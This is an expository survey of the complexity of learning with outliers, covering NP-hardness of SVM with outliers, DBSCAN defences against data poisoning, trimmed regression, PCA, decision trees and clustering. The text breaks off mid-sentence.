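There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 points to discard from 1,000. A common shortcut is to train on some of the points, keep the n − z points that fit the result best, retrain on those, and repeat until nothing changes. This is fast, but it can stop at a local optimum with a much narrower margin than the best one. Even the best choice may not remove the planted points. If they lie far from the boundary, discarding genuine points near the boundary can widen the margin more.

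In the simplest version of the problem, the SVM has to separate a single class of points from the origin. This means finding a vector w with w·x ≥ 1 for every point x that the algorithm keeps. The margin is the distance from the origin to the hyperplane w·x = 1, which is 1/‖w‖, so the shortest w gives the widest margin.

Ding and colleagues proved that even in this one-class version, deciding whether some n − z points have at least a given margin is NP-complete. The two-class version is at least as hard, because we can turn a one-class problem into a two-class one by putting z + 1 copies of the origin into the second class, so that discarding z points can't remove them all.

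### Turning a formula into training data

The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT. It adapts one that Nimrod Megiddo published in 1990 for covering a set of points with two unit balls. The reduction starts with a formula that has l variables u₁, …, u_l and m clauses, each containing three different variables. It turns the formula into a dataset in l + 1 dimensions with two kinds of point.

Each coordinate i from 1 to l + 1 has a pair of opposite points, e_i and −e_i, where e_i has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Each clause adds one more point, which has α in position i if the clause contains u_i, −α if it contains not-u_i, and 0 if it contains neither. The last coordinate of this point is 3α, where α can be any number above 1/2. There are n = 2(l + 1) + m points in total, and the algorithm must discard z = l + 1 of them.

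Ding and colleagues argue in terms of distances and angles, but the argument is shorter in terms of w:

1. The algorithm can't keep both e_i and −e_i, because w_i ≥ 1 and −w_i ≥ 1 contradict each other. There are l + 1 pairs and l + 1 discards, so it must discard exactly one point from each pair and keep every clause point.
2. Keeping e_i forces w_i ≥ 1, which stands for "u_i is true". Keeping −e_i forces w_i ≤ −1, which stands for "u_i is false". The choice of discards is therefore a truth assignment.
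3. Every coordinate of w is now at least 1 in size, so ‖w‖ is at least √(l + 1) and the margin is at most 1/√(l + 1). The margin reaches this threshold only if every coordinate is exactly 1 or −1.
4. Suppose it does, and that the last coordinate is 1. For a clause point q, the product w·q is then 3α, plus α for each true literal in the clause, minus α for each false one. If all three literals are false, the total is 0 and the point violates the requirement w·q ≥ 1. If at least one is true, the total is at least 2α, which is more than 1. (If the last coordinate is −1, the total is never above 0, so this choice always fails.)

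The margin can therefore reach 1/√(l + 1) exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. An algorithm that always found the widest margin would solve 3-SAT. The theorem assumes only that P differs from NP and does not depend on ETH.

A small example has three variables, α = 1 and the single clause (u₁ or not-u₂ or u₃). Its nine points in four dimensions are the eight points ±e₁ to ±e₄ and the clause point q = (1, −1, 1, 3). The algorithm must discard four of them, and the threshold is 1/√4 = 0.5.

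Setting u₁ and u₂ to true and u₃ to false satisfies the clause. The algorithm keeps e₁, e₂, −e₃ and e₄, and the shortest candidate is w = (1, 1, −1, 1). This gives w·q = 1 − 1 − 1 + 3 = 2, so the clause point is safely beyond the hyperplane and the margin is 0.5.

The only assignment that falsifies the clause makes u₁ false, u₂ true and u₃ false. The candidate is now w = (−1, 1, −1, 1), which gives w·q = 0, so the margin has to shrink to accommodate the clause point. Ding and colleagues bound the new margin using only q and the mean of the other four kept points, and their formula gives at most 0.495. The exact margin is lower. The smallest increase in the norm of w that raises w·q to 1 comes from increasing the last coordinate to 4/3, which gives a margin of 3/√43, or about 0.457.

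The problem is still hard when the attacker plants a smaller, more realistic share of the points than four out of nine. One can add 91 points along the fourth axis, at (0, 0, 0, 2) and beyond, without changing either margin. The algorithm then has to find four points to discard among 100. The same padding works for larger formulas, so the problem stays NP-hard when only a few per cent of the points are to be discarded.

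### How much the theorem rules out

A practitioner might accept a margin close to the widest. The reduction gives little evidence about whether finding one is hard, because its gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas shrinks as the formulas grow. By Ding and colleagues' bound, a falsifying choice reduces the margin by a fraction of at least about 1/(24(l + 1)) when α = 1. This lower bound is about 1% for three variables and 0.04% for a hundred.

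A gap of this size rules out only the strongest kind of approximation scheme. A *polynomial-time approximation scheme* (PTAS) comes within a factor 1 − ε of the optimum in polynomial time for each fixed ε, but its running time may grow very fast as ε shrinks, for instance like n^(1/ε). A *fully polynomial* scheme (FPTAS) must also run in time polynomial in 1/ε. Distinguishing satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones requires an ε slightly smaller than the gap, so 1/ε is proportional to l. An FPTAS would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. A PTAS that takes n^(1/ε) steps would be slower than trying all 2^l assignments, so its existence would not contradict the hardness of 3-SAT.

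It is trivial to approximate the optimum on these datasets. If we keep the points corresponding to any truth assignment, along with e_(l+1) and all the clause points, the margin with α = 1 is at least 1/√(l + 16/9), however many clauses the assignment falsifies. For a hundred variables, this bound is within 0.4% of the threshold.

Ding and colleagues nevertheless describe their theorem as ruling out a polynomial-time (1 − ε)-approximation for any given ε. Their proof does not show this, but it follows from a much older result that their paper does not cite. In *The Densest Hemisphere Problem* (1978), Johnson and Preparata studied how to find the hemisphere that contains the most of n given points on a sphere. The problem came from political science, where each point represents a voter's preferences on d issues and the axis of the best hemisphere is a position that a majority is likely to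 support. They proved that deciding whether some hemisphere contains at least a given number of points is NP-complete, whether or not points on its boundary count.

If boundary points do not count, a hemisphere containing n − z points exists exactly when some n − z points have a positive margin from the origin. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm that discards exactly z points can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimal margin, even a millionth. An algorithm with such a guarantee would find a positive margin whenever one exists, and so would solve the hemisphere problem. It also follows directly that the one-class problem is NP-hard, which Ding and colleagues believed they were the first to prove.

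Johnson and Preparata's construction uses only whole-number coordinates between −4 and 4, so the problem is hard even when the numbers are small. The hardness does depend on the dimension growing. For a fixed dimension d, their algorithm takes on the order of n^(d−1) log n steps, and they recommend it for d up to about 4.

### Soft margins and penalties

Ding and colleagues treat only hard margins because, they argue, the soft-margin problem is more complicated and should therefore be harder. This is a guess, since a more flexible objective can make a problem easier. When no points are discarded, soft-margin and hard-margin training are both convex.

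For the one-class problem, however, the same points do yield a proof of NP-hardness. Suppose the algorithm minimises ‖w‖² plus twice the total hinge loss on the points it keeps, where a point x has loss max(0, 1 − w·x). If it keeps one point of a pair, that pair's coordinate adds at least 1 to this objective, and exactly 1 only when w_i is 1 or −1 with the matching sign. If it keeps both points, the coordinate adds at least 4, and if it discards both, the coordinate may add 0. Since there are only l + 1 discards, for every pair the algorithm discards completely it must keep another pair completely, and the two together add at least 4 instead of 2. The objective is therefore at least l + 1, and it equals l + 1 only when w represents a satisfying assignment and no clause point has any loss. This proves that the soft-margin version is also NP-hard to solve exactly, but not that it is any harder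 than the hard-margin version.

Another variant allows any number of discards but adds a fixed penalty for every point that is misclassified or inside the margin. Santana, Serrano and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines with the Hard-Margin Loss*, note that this problem is also NP-hard. They solve it exactly with integer programming, a general technique for optimisation with yes-or-no decisions. They report that earlier exact methods did not scale well and that heuristics did not consistently find good solutions.

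No paper since 2021 seems to have sharpened the complexity classification of SVM with outliers. The most recent work on the subject, *Outliers and the Hard-Margin Linear SVM in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (2026), is statistical. It studies an ordinary SVM, which discards no points, when the number of points is fixed and the dimension grows without limit. In that setting, m equally distant outliers act like a single outlier that is m times closer.

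### Discarding slightly more than z points

Johnson and Preparata's result is less restrictive for an algorithm that may discard a few extra points. Ding and Xu (2015), in *Random Gradient Descent Tree*, gave an algorithm that, for any ε and δ between 0 and 1, discards at most (1 + δ)z points and achieves at least 1 − ε times the widest margin possible with z discards.

They start from Gilbert's algorithm, a 1966 method for clean data. It uses the fact that the margin of a set of points equals the distance from the origin to the set's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. The algorithm keeps a candidate v inside the hull. At each step it finds the point in the set that extends least far in the direction of v, then moves v to the place nearest the origin on the line segment between them. If R is the diameter of the set divided by its margin, about 4R²/ε steps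 are enough to come within a factor 1 − ε of the best margin. This bound does not depend on the number of points or the dimension.

The method fails with outliers because the point that extends least far may be a planted one at every step. Ding and Xu instead look at the (1 + δ)z points that extend least far. At most z of them are outside the optimal set, so a random choice among them is good, meaning in the optimal set, with probability at least δ/(1 + δ), which is 1/3 when δ = 1/2. The algorithm can't identify the good choices, so it draws several points at each step and continues separately from each one, which produces a tree of candidates. If the starting point is also good, then with high probability at least one branch contains only good choices, and some candidate on that branch has the required margin. For two classes, the algorithm works the same way with differences between points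 of the two classes.

The running time is linear in both n and d, but the size of the tree grows exponentially in a function of R/ε. Suppose the diameter is four times the margin, which is generous, and ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/2. To keep the failure probability due to sampling at or below 10%, by Ding and Xu's formulas, the tree needs about 12,000 levels, with about 35 children per node. Their method did better than several popular techniques in most of their experiments, but those experiments can't have used trees of this size.

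Ding (2023), in *Sublinear Time Algorithms for Several Geometric Optimization (With Outliers) Problems*, describes a version that follows one random branch at a time and starts again if it fails. It needs about (1 + 1/δ)^(cR²/ε) attempts for some constant c. For the same example, even with c = 1, that is 3¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁷⁶, attempts. Ding also removes the dependence on n by using only a random sample at each step, whose size does not depend on n, and picking a point from the part of the sample that extends least far. This lowers the chance of a good choice, so the algorithm needs even more attempts.

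The extra discards are natural for an algorithm that works from samples, because a small sample isn't enough to tell whether a hyperplane cuts off z points or z + 1. Ding (2020), in *A Sub-linear Time Framework for Geometric Optimization with Outliers in High Dimensions*, studies the related problem of finding the smallest ball that contains all but z of the points. It shows that an algorithm whose running time does not depend on n can't guarantee a radius less than twice the optimum unless it may discard more than z points.

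When the margin is wide, though, discarding more than z points makes training faster but is not strictly necessary. Gilbert's algorithm, run on the optimal set alone, would use a sequence of about 4R²/ε points. One can try every sequence of that length from the whole dataset and, for each resulting direction, keep the n − z points that extend farthest along it. One of these sequences must be the one Gilbert's algorithm would use. This method discards exactly z points and takes about n^(4R²/ε) attempts, which is polynomial in n for fixed R and ε. It does not contradict the hardness results, because R grows with the size of the formula. In the datasets built from 3-SAT with α = 1, R² can be as large as 15(l + 1).

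Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve this problem in time polynomial in n, d and R, even if it may discard many more points than necessary. This follows from a 2010 theorem by Feldman and colleagues, which shows that when a conjunction agrees with 99% of the examples, finding a halfspace that agrees with 51% of them is NP-hard. The examples that agree with the conjunction have a margin of at least 1/√d and a diameter of at most √d, so R is at most d. An algorithm that could discard 49% of the points instead of 1%, and found any positive margin in time polynomial in n, d and R, would therefore find such a halfspace in polynomial time.

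Reducing the dimension can speed up the search without changing the conclusions above. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Random Projection and Recovery for High Dimensional Optimization With Arbitrary Outliers*, project the data onto randomly chosen directions, run any existing algorithm for SVM with outliers there, and map the solution back to the original space. They proved that this nearly preserves the margin if the number of directions is of order R⁴ log n/ε², where R now uses the diameter of the whole dataset, including the planted points. With R = 4 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 25,600 log n directions before counting the hidden constant. The guarantee is therefore useful only for very high-dimensional data, and an attacker can weaken it by planting a point far away.

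### Cleaning the data before training

A defender can try to identify the planted points directly and train an ordinary SVM on the rest, instead of searching for the widest margin. Ding and colleagues analysed one such defence, which uses DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm from 1996. DBSCAN has two settings, a radius r and a number MinPts. A point is a *core point* if more than MinPts points lie within distance r of it. Core points within r of one another belong to the same cluster, which also includes any other points within r of its core points. The remaining points are outliers. The defender runs DBSCAN on each class separately and keeps only the largest cluster in each.

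The theorem behind this defence assumes that the clean points are drawn independently from a connected region with a smooth boundary, that every planted point is more than some distance δ₁ from the region, and that there are fewer planted points than clean ones. The distance r is the smaller of δ₁ and the boundary's smallest radius of curvature. If there are enough clean points to fill the region densely, then with constant probability they all end up in one cluster. No planted point is within r of a clean one, so the planted points can form only smaller, separate clusters, and the largest cluster is then exactly the clean data.

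The number of clean points this takes depends on the region's *doubling dimension*, the smallest number k such that 2^k balls of half the radius can always cover the part of the region inside any ball. For data on a flat sheet, k is roughly the dimension of the sheet, even if the sheet lies in a space with thousands of dimensions. The required sample size grows exponentially with k but does not depend on the dimension of the surrounding space. For uniform data in a region ten times as wide as r, the theorem requires about 2 × 10⁸ points when k = 2 and about 10¹⁸ when k = 5, if one sets the hidden constants to 1 and ignores logarithmic factors. Ding and colleagues concede that the bound is probably too conservative, because it requires removing every planted point and keeping every clean one.

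Their experiments used far fewer points. They poisoned three public datasets of 1,520 to 8,124 examples at rates of 4 to 10%. The ALFA attack flips labels, and the MIN-MAX attack inserts new points. The table shows how well three cleaning methods identified the planted points: DBSCAN, a method that removes points far from the centre of their class, and a method that removes points with a high training loss. The F₁ score combines the share of planted points that a method caught with the share of its removals that were planted, and a perfect score is 1. Each entry gives the range over the four poisoning rates.

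| Dataset | Attack | DBSCAN | Distance from centre | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | ALFA | 1.00 | 0.39–0.60 | below 0.1–0.70 |
| Letter | MIN-MAX | 1.00 | below 0.1 | below 0.1–0.19 |
| Mushrooms | ALFA | 0.72–0.86 | 0.34–0.40 | below 0.1–0.60 |
| Mushrooms | MIN-MAX | 0.72–0.87 | 0.65–0.69 | below 0.1–0.37 |
| Satimage | ALFA | 1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.41–0.71 |
| Satimage | MIN-MAX | 0.95–0.98 | 0.63–0.88 | 0.34–0.52 |

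DBSCAN also gave considerably better classification accuracy than the other defences on these datasets. In tests on synthetic data, most methods lost accuracy quickly as the data's intrinsic complexity grew, but much less when only the surrounding dimension grew, as the theory predicts.

The defender in these experiments knew how many points the attacker had planted, and adjusted r until the largest cluster had the right size. A more serious limitation is the assumption that planted points lie far from the clean data. Ding and colleagues justify this for label flipping, because a point whose true class is one of the two lies at least a margin's width away from the other. But an attacker who inserts new points can put them anywhere, including within r of the clean region, where DBSCAN will add them to the main cluster. Biggio and colleagues' attack already moved its planted 7, which was labelled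 as a 1, towards the 1s. Neither attack in the experiments adapted to DBSCAN, so the scores do not show how well DBSCAN would withstand an attacker who knew it was being used.

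## Which other problems of discarding outliers have been classified?

Ding and colleagues ended their paper on support vector machines by asking how hard other learning problems become in trimmed form, where the learner must also choose z of the n points to discard. Partial answers exist for regression, principal component analysis, decision trees and clustering. For regression and principal component analysis, the difficulty lies in choosing the fit and the discards together, since each is easy to find given the other. Linear algebra finds the best fit once the discards are fixed, and the points to discard for a given fit are the z that fit worst.

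### Least trimmed squares

Linear regression predicts a number y from a vector x of d features, using the formula w·x. Ordinary least squares finds the w that minimises the sum of (y − w·x)² over all the points. This takes polynomial time, but an attacker can move w arbitrarily far by planting one point with a huge y. In 1984 Peter Rousseeuw proposed *least trimmed squares*, which minimises the same sum over only the n − z points with the smallest errors.

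When d is small, a computer can find the exact optimum. Each w ranks the points by the size of their errors |y − w·x|, and the ranking determines which points to discard. Two points can swap places only where their errors are equal in size, which happens on at most two hyperplanes in the space of possible w. The pairs give about n² hyperplanes, which divide the space into at most about n^(2d) regions. The discarded points are the same throughout each region, so an algorithm can solve one ordinary regression per region and keep the best result. David Mount and colleagues published faster exact algorithms in 2014, but the exponent in their running time also grows with d.

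Whether the exponent has to grow is a question for *parameterised complexity*, which measures running time by a parameter k as well as by the input size N. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable*, or FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·N^c, where f is any computable function and c is a constant. One example is vertex cover, the problem of finding k vertices that touch every edge of a graph. An algorithm can pick any untouched edge and try each of its two endpoints, repeating this until it has chosen k vertices. This creates at most 2^k branches, or about a thousand for k = 10, regardless of the graph's size.

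No such algorithm is known for *Clique*, the problem of finding k vertices that are all joined to one another. A graph with 1,000 vertices has about 10²³ sets of ten vertices to check. A problem is *W[1]-hard* if Clique reduces to it with a new parameter that depends only on k. The usual assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], is that Clique is not fixed-parameter tractable. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) compares this assumption's role in the field to that of P ≠ NP.

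Least trimmed squares is W[1]-hard in the dimension, by a short reduction from *Multicoloured Clique*. In this version of Clique the vertices come in k groups, and the clique must contain one vertex from each. (Ordinary Clique reduces to it if one makes k copies of the vertex set.) Suppose each group has nine vertices, numbered 1 to 9, and give w one coordinate per group. The dataset has two kinds of point:

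- Vertex 3 of group 1 becomes a point that w fits exactly when w₁ = 3.
- An edge between vertex 3 of group 1 and vertex 7 of group 2 becomes a point that w fits exactly when w₁ + 10w₂ = 73.

No w can fit two vertices in the same group, or two edges between the same pair of groups, because the two equations would have the same left side and different right sides. So w fits at most k + k(k − 1)/2 points. To fit that many, it must fit one vertex in every group and, for every pair of groups, an edge that joins their two fitted vertices, so the fitted vertices form a clique. Larger groups need a multiplier larger than 10, but nothing else changes.

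An algorithm that keeps this many points and achieves zero error whenever possible therefore solves Multicoloured Clique, with d = k. An algorithm that approximates the minimum error within any factor does too, because it must achieve zero error whenever the minimum is zero. So no algorithm approximates least trimmed squares within any factor in time f(d)·n^c unless FPT = W[1], or in time polynomial in both n and d unless P = NP. The reduction discards most of the data, but adding copies of the point x = 0, y = 0, which every w fits, can make the discarded share arbitrarily small.

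Discarding extra points does not make the high-dimensional problem tractable. Guruswami and Raghavendra proved in 2007 that even when some w fits 99% of a set of linear equations exactly, it is NP-hard to find a w that fits 1% of them. The datasets in all these hardness proofs are contrived, and regression is much easier when the clean points come from a well-behaved distribution.

### Principal component analysis

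*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the r-dimensional subspace that minimises the total squared distance to a set of n points in d dimensions. A standard matrix decomposition solves it efficiently. In the trimmed version, the learner may first discard z points. *Refined Complexity of PCA with Outliers* (Fomin, Golovach and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact algorithm for this version that runs in time n^O(d²), and a lower bound on the running time that limits how much the algorithm can be improved.

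The algorithm extends the idea of ranking points by their errors. For a given subspace, the points to discard are the z farthest from it. Fomin and colleagues describe each subspace by a matrix whose rows are perpendicular unit vectors, so every squared distance is a quadratic polynomial in the matrix entries. For each pair of points, the matrices whose subspaces are equally far from both form a curved surface. These surfaces divide the space of matrices into cells, and every matrix in a cell leads to the same discarded points. An algorithm from computational algebraic geometry finds a matrix in every cell, and ordinary PCA is then run on the points that remain after each set of discards.

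For a line through the origin in three dimensions and 1,000 points, the bound on the number of PCA runs is about 2.5 × 10¹¹, ignoring a constant factor. This is large, but much smaller than the roughly 10²³ ways to choose even ten points to discard. The bound on the number of cells is the same for any number z of discarded points.

The lower bound states that, for any constant ω ≥ 1, no algorithm comes within a factor ω of the optimum in time f(d)·N^o(d) unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis fails. Here N is the number of bits in the input and f is any computable function. The proof is another reduction from Multicoloured Clique, this time with r = k and d = 2k, so that each group of vertices has a pair of coordinates. If the graph has m edges, the dataset contains the following points:

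- For each group there are m identical *anchor* points, which have the same large number a in both of the group's coordinates and 0 elsewhere.
- For each edge there is one point. If the edge joins vertex s of one group to vertex t of another, the point has c(a − s) and ca in the first group's coordinates, c(a − t) and ca in the second group's, and 0 elsewhere. The multiplier c is 9a.

The algorithm may discard m − k(k − 1)/2 points, which is just enough to remove all the edges outside a clique.

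Suppose the graph has a clique containing vertex s_i of each group i. Take the subspace spanned by k vectors, where the i-th vector has entries a − s_i and a in the coordinates of group i. Each edge point of the clique is c times the sum of two of these vectors, so it contributes no error. Each anchor for group i is at most s_i away from the subspace. Since each group has p vertices, the total error is at most kmp².

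If there is no clique, the error is more than ω times as large. The learner discards fewer than m points, so at least one complete set of k anchors remains, and fitting these anchors uses up all k dimensions. The subspace can still tilt slightly within each pair of coordinates, and the tilt represents the choice of a vertex. Two kept edges that require different vertices in the same group need different tilts, and the multiplier c turns this mismatch into a large error. In both reductions, the fitted model holds one number per group, and the learner must find numbers that agree with enough edges.

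### What survives for PCA without the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The hypothesis is now known to be false, but the proof used it only to rule out an algorithm for Multicoloured Clique with running time f(k)·n^o(k). The theorem therefore still holds if one assumes this lower bound directly, and a weaker lower bound for Multicoloured Clique would give a correspondingly weaker theorem.

The reduction needs only the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1] to show that no algorithm approximates PCA with outliers within a constant factor in time f(d)·N^c. The refutation does not affect this assumption. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies FPT ≠ W[1], but nobody has proved the converse. However, FPT ≠ W[1] alone does not rule out a running time such as N^√d, which the original theorem ruled out.

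Recovering the full theorem requires a more precise assumption, and Szeider proposed a suitable one after the refutation. In the *k×k Clique* problem, the vertices form a grid with k rows of k vertices, and the clique must contain one vertex from each row. There are k^k candidates, so exhaustive search takes 2^O(k log k) time. Szeider hypothesized that no algorithm solves this problem in 2^o(k log k) time. Molter reports that Szeider showed this hypothesis rules out F(k)·n^o(k) time for Clique, which is the bound the PCA theorem needs.

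The new 3-SAT algorithms do not seem to threaten the hypothesis, because the direct ways of writing k×k Clique as a logical formula use either too many variables or clauses that grow with k. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, add that a faster algorithm for Clique found in 2026 improves only the constant in the exponent for k×k Clique. They prefer to rely on Stearns and Hunt's *Satisfiability Hypothesis* of 1990, under which no algorithm decides whether a formula of length L is satisfiable in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is too coarse to recover the exact exponent for k×k Clique, since their method rules out only running times of 2^O(k^(1−ε)).

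Even the full theorem leaves a gap between the lower bound and the running time of Fomin and colleagues' algorithm. The exponent in that running time is proportional to d times the smaller of r and d − r, which is proportional to d for a line or a hyperplane. In the reduction, r is half of d, so the algorithm's exponent is proportional to d², but the lower bound excludes only exponents that grow more slowly than d.

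The complexity also changes if the adversary corrupts individual entries of the data matrix instead of whole points. In the noiseless case, the problem is to decide whether changing at most z entries can reduce the rank to r. Fomin and co-workers showed earlier that this problem is fixed-parameter tractable in r and z together, but W[1]-hard in z alone.

### Finding a subspace in high dimensions

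An algorithm whose exponent grows with d is useless in hundreds of dimensions, so the problem must be relaxed in some other way. One way is to assume that the outliers have no structure. Hardt and Moitra's algorithm requires that more than a fraction r/d of the points lie in the subspace and that the outliers be in general position. It draws random samples of d points. If more than r of the sampled points lie in the subspace, those points are linearly dependent, while outliers in general position are not part of any dependence. The algorithm can therefore recover the subspace from the dependent points. For r = 10, d = 100 and 15% clean points, a sample contains about 15 clean points, more than the 11 needed.

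An adversary could just as well put outliers in a small subspace of their own as in general position. To show how hard the problem then becomes, Hardt and Moitra turned graphs into data. Each vertex gets a coordinate, and an edge between vertices i and j becomes a point with a 1 in positions i and j and 0 elsewhere. A set of edges that touches v vertices spans between v/2 and v dimensions. For example, the 45 possible edges among ten vertices span only ten dimensions, while 45 edges that share no vertices span 45. Finding a small subspace with many points therefore amounts to finding a small set of vertices with many edges among them.

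If the learner has to respect both r and z, deciding whether zero error is possible is NP-hard, and so is approximating the best error within any factor. This follows from the hardness of finding cliques, because for r ≥ 5, an r-dimensional subspace contains r(r − 1)/2 of the edge points only if the graph has a clique of r vertices.

Bhaskara and Kumar (2018), in *Low Rank Approximation in the Presence of Outliers*, relaxed both limits. Their simpler algorithm builds a subspace in rounds. Each round, it finds the z points farthest from the current subspace. If these account for at least half of the error in excess of the target, it discards them. Otherwise, it recomputes the subspace with r more dimensions. Either way, the excess falls by at least half. If the best subspace captures 99% of the squared length of the data and the learner accepts an error 50% above the optimum, about eight rounds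 are enough. The algorithm may then discard up to eight times as many points and use up to eight times as many dimensions as the optimum.

Their main algorithm discards at most (1 + δ)z points and comes within a factor 1 + ε of the best error, with a subspace of dimension

O((r/ε⁶)·(log(n/z) + 2/δ)).

The algorithm repeatedly draws a small random sample, sets aside the points close to the sample's span, and continues with the rest. This works because, with reasonable probability, the clean points in a random sample span a subspace that fits a constant fraction of the other clean points well. The dependence on ε makes the guarantee theoretical. For 5% outliers, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the explicit constant in the proof gives more than 23,000 dimensions for every dimension of the target, so the bound is uninformative unless the data have far more dimensions than that.

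Some increase in dimension is probably unavoidable. Using Hardt and Moitra's edge points, Bhaskara and Kumar proved that if the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis holds, then for any constant C there is a δ > 0 such that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a multiplicative approximation with Cr dimensions and at most (1 + δ)z discards. A small set of vertices with few edges leading out has many edges inside, and these edges give many points in a small subspace. If nearly all the edges of every small set lead outside it, only a much larger subspace can contain as many points. Almost all the points in the reduction are outliers, but adding many copies of one vector perpendicular to all the others reduces the share of outliers to a small constant.

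When the learner may discard at most z points, Bhaskara and Kumar derived a larger increase, by a factor n^c for some constant c > 0, from a conjecture about finding the smallest subgraph with a given number of edges. A result almost as strong now follows from the Satisfiability Hypothesis. According to Brunner and colleagues, the hypothesis implies that when an n-vertex graph contains an r-clique, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find r vertices with even 1/2^((log n)^(1−ε)) times as many edges as the clique. Suppose an algorithm found a subspace of gr dimensions that contained r(r − 1)/2 edge points. The corresponding edges would touch at most 2gr vertices, and r of those vertices chosen at random would contain about 1/(4g²) times as many edges as the clique. So g must grow faster than any power of log n, though perhaps more slowly than any power of n.

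### Small decision trees

A decision tree classifies an example by a sequence of tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold. Small trees are easier to interpret, but unlike regression and PCA, finding the smallest tree that fits a dataset is NP-hard even without outliers. The effect of outliers therefore shows up only in the problem's parameterised complexity.

Let s be the number of tests in a decision tree, and let δ_max be the largest number of features in which a positive and a negative example differ. Eiben and colleagues showed that finding a small tree that classifies every example correctly is fixed-parameter tractable in s and δ_max together. Gahlawat and Zehavi (2025), in *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers*, proved that if the tree may misclassify up to t examples, the problem becomes W[1]-hard in the same two parameters, even when δ_max is at most 3. The same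 holds if the tree's depth is limited instead of its size.

The reduction is from *Partial Vertex Cover*, in which k vertices need to touch only p of a graph's m edges. Each vertex becomes a yes-or-no feature. Each edge becomes a negative example with a "yes" for its two endpoints, and the positive examples have a "no" for every vertex. A tree that tests k vertices can recognise every edge they touch. The remaining edges have a "no" for all k vertices, as the positive examples do, so the tree misclassifies them. The allowance for outliers is therefore m − p. An extra feature gives each example a different number. Positive and negative examples alternate in this numbering, and the reduction repeats the whole dataset many times so that a small tree gains too little by testing the number.

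The underlying graph problems, vertex cover and partial vertex cover, show why allowing outliers matters. In ordinary vertex cover, the algorithm picks one of the two endpoints of each uncovered edge, which gives at most 2^k branches. In the partial version, it may also leave the edge uncovered, and k doesn't limit how often it does this. If it may leave at most t edges uncovered, there are three choices per edge and at most 3^(k+t) branches, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in k and t together. Gahlawat and Zehavi proved that learning decision trees with outliers is likewise fixed-parameter tractable in s, δ_max and t together. This helps when an adversary plants only a few examples, but if it corrupts 1% of 10,000 examples, t is 100, and an algorithm whose running time is exponential in t would take too long to run.

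### Why clustering is easier

Clustering with outliers has much better approximation algorithms. Bhaskara and Kumar point out that many clustering problems have efficient algorithms that come within a constant factor of the optimum without using extra centres or discarding extra points.

The reason is easiest to see with a single centre. Suppose the learner wants to keep n − z of n points and choose a centre that minimises the total squared distance to them. The best centre is the mean of the kept points. Replacing it with a random kept point exactly doubles the total on average, so at least one kept point gives a total at most twice the optimum. An algorithm can therefore try each of the n points as the centre and keep the n − z points nearest to it. This takes polynomial time in any dimension and needs no assumption about the outliers.

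In the *k-centre* problem, the aim is to choose k centres so that every kept point lies within a distance ρ of one of them, with ρ as small as possible. In 2001 Charikar, Khuller, Mount and Narasimhan gave a greedy algorithm for the version with outliers. For a guessed value of ρ, it finds the ball of radius ρ around a data point that contains the most uncovered points, covers everything within 3ρ of its centre, and repeats this k times. If the ball overlaps an optimal cluster, every point of that cluster is within 3ρ of the ball's centre, so the algorithm covers the whole cluster. If it overlaps none of the remaining clusters, it contains at least as many uncovered points as any of them. Either way, the algorithm covers as many points as the optimum does, at three times the radius. Later algorithms reduced the factor to 2, which is also the limit for clean data unless P = NP, so having to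 choose which points to discard does not worsen the best achievable guarantee.

A single data point can stand in for a cluster centre, but regression and PCA need about d points to determine a hyperplane, and trying every set of d points takes time of order n^d. A wide-margin SVM falls in between, since about 4R²/ε points are enough to describe a nearly optimal direction. Regression and PCA also have no equivalent of enlarging a ball to make up for a bad choice, since a regression that fits most of the clean points exactly can be wrong by any amount on the others.

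| Problem | Best known when discarding points | What is ruled out | Assumption | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least trimmed squares | Exact in n^O(d) | Any approximation factor in f(d)·n^c | FPT ≠ W[1] | Constant in the exponent, if the k×k Clique Hypothesis holds |
| PCA with outliers | Exact in n^O(d²) | Constant factor in f(d)·N^c | FPT ≠ W[1] | Whether an exponent below d is possible |
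| PCA with outliers | Exact in n^O(d²) | Constant factor in f(d)·N^o(d) | k×k Clique Hypothesis | Exponent between d and d² |
| Subspace recovery, outliers in general position | Efficient above a clean fraction of r/d | Efficient recovery below r/d | Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis | Assumption unproved |
| Low-rank approximation, (1 + δ)z discards | About (r/ε⁶)(log(n/z) + 2/δ) dimensions | Cr dimensions for small enough δ | Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis | Assumption unproved; best dependence on δ and ε |
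| Low-rank approximation, exactly z discards | No useful worst-case guarantee in high dimensions | Any factor with exactly r dimensions | P ≠ NP | How many extra dimensions are enough |
| Small decision trees | FPT in s, δ_max and t | FPT in s and δ_max alone | FPT ≠ W[1] | Large t |
| k-centre clustering | Within a factor 2 | Any factor below 2 | P ≠ NP | None |

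## Is it easier when the adversary may only move points a little?

In the problems so far, the adversary could replace a few points with anything. Suppose instead that it may move every point a limited distance but may not change the labels. For linear classifiers, this makes the problem much easier. Training an SVM against the worst such movement is a convex problem, whereas finding the best z points to discard is NP-hard.

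The difference arises because the maximum of several convex functions is always convex, but the minimum may not be. Once the positions of the points are fixed, the total hinge loss is a convex function of the weights. A learner that prepares for the worst movement minimises the largest of many such functions, which is therefore convex. A learner that discards points minimises the smallest of many such functions, one for each choice of discards, and this can have many local minima. For example, the larger of |w − 1| and |w + 1| is |w| + 1, which has a single minimum at 0, while the smaller has minima at 1 and −1.

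### The worst-case hinge loss

Suppose the adversary may add any vector u of length at most δ to a point x with label y. This changes the point's score, y(w·x − θ), by y(w·u). The most the score can fall is δ‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the *dual norm* of w, defined as the largest value of w·u over all u of length at most 1. The worst-case hinge loss is therefore

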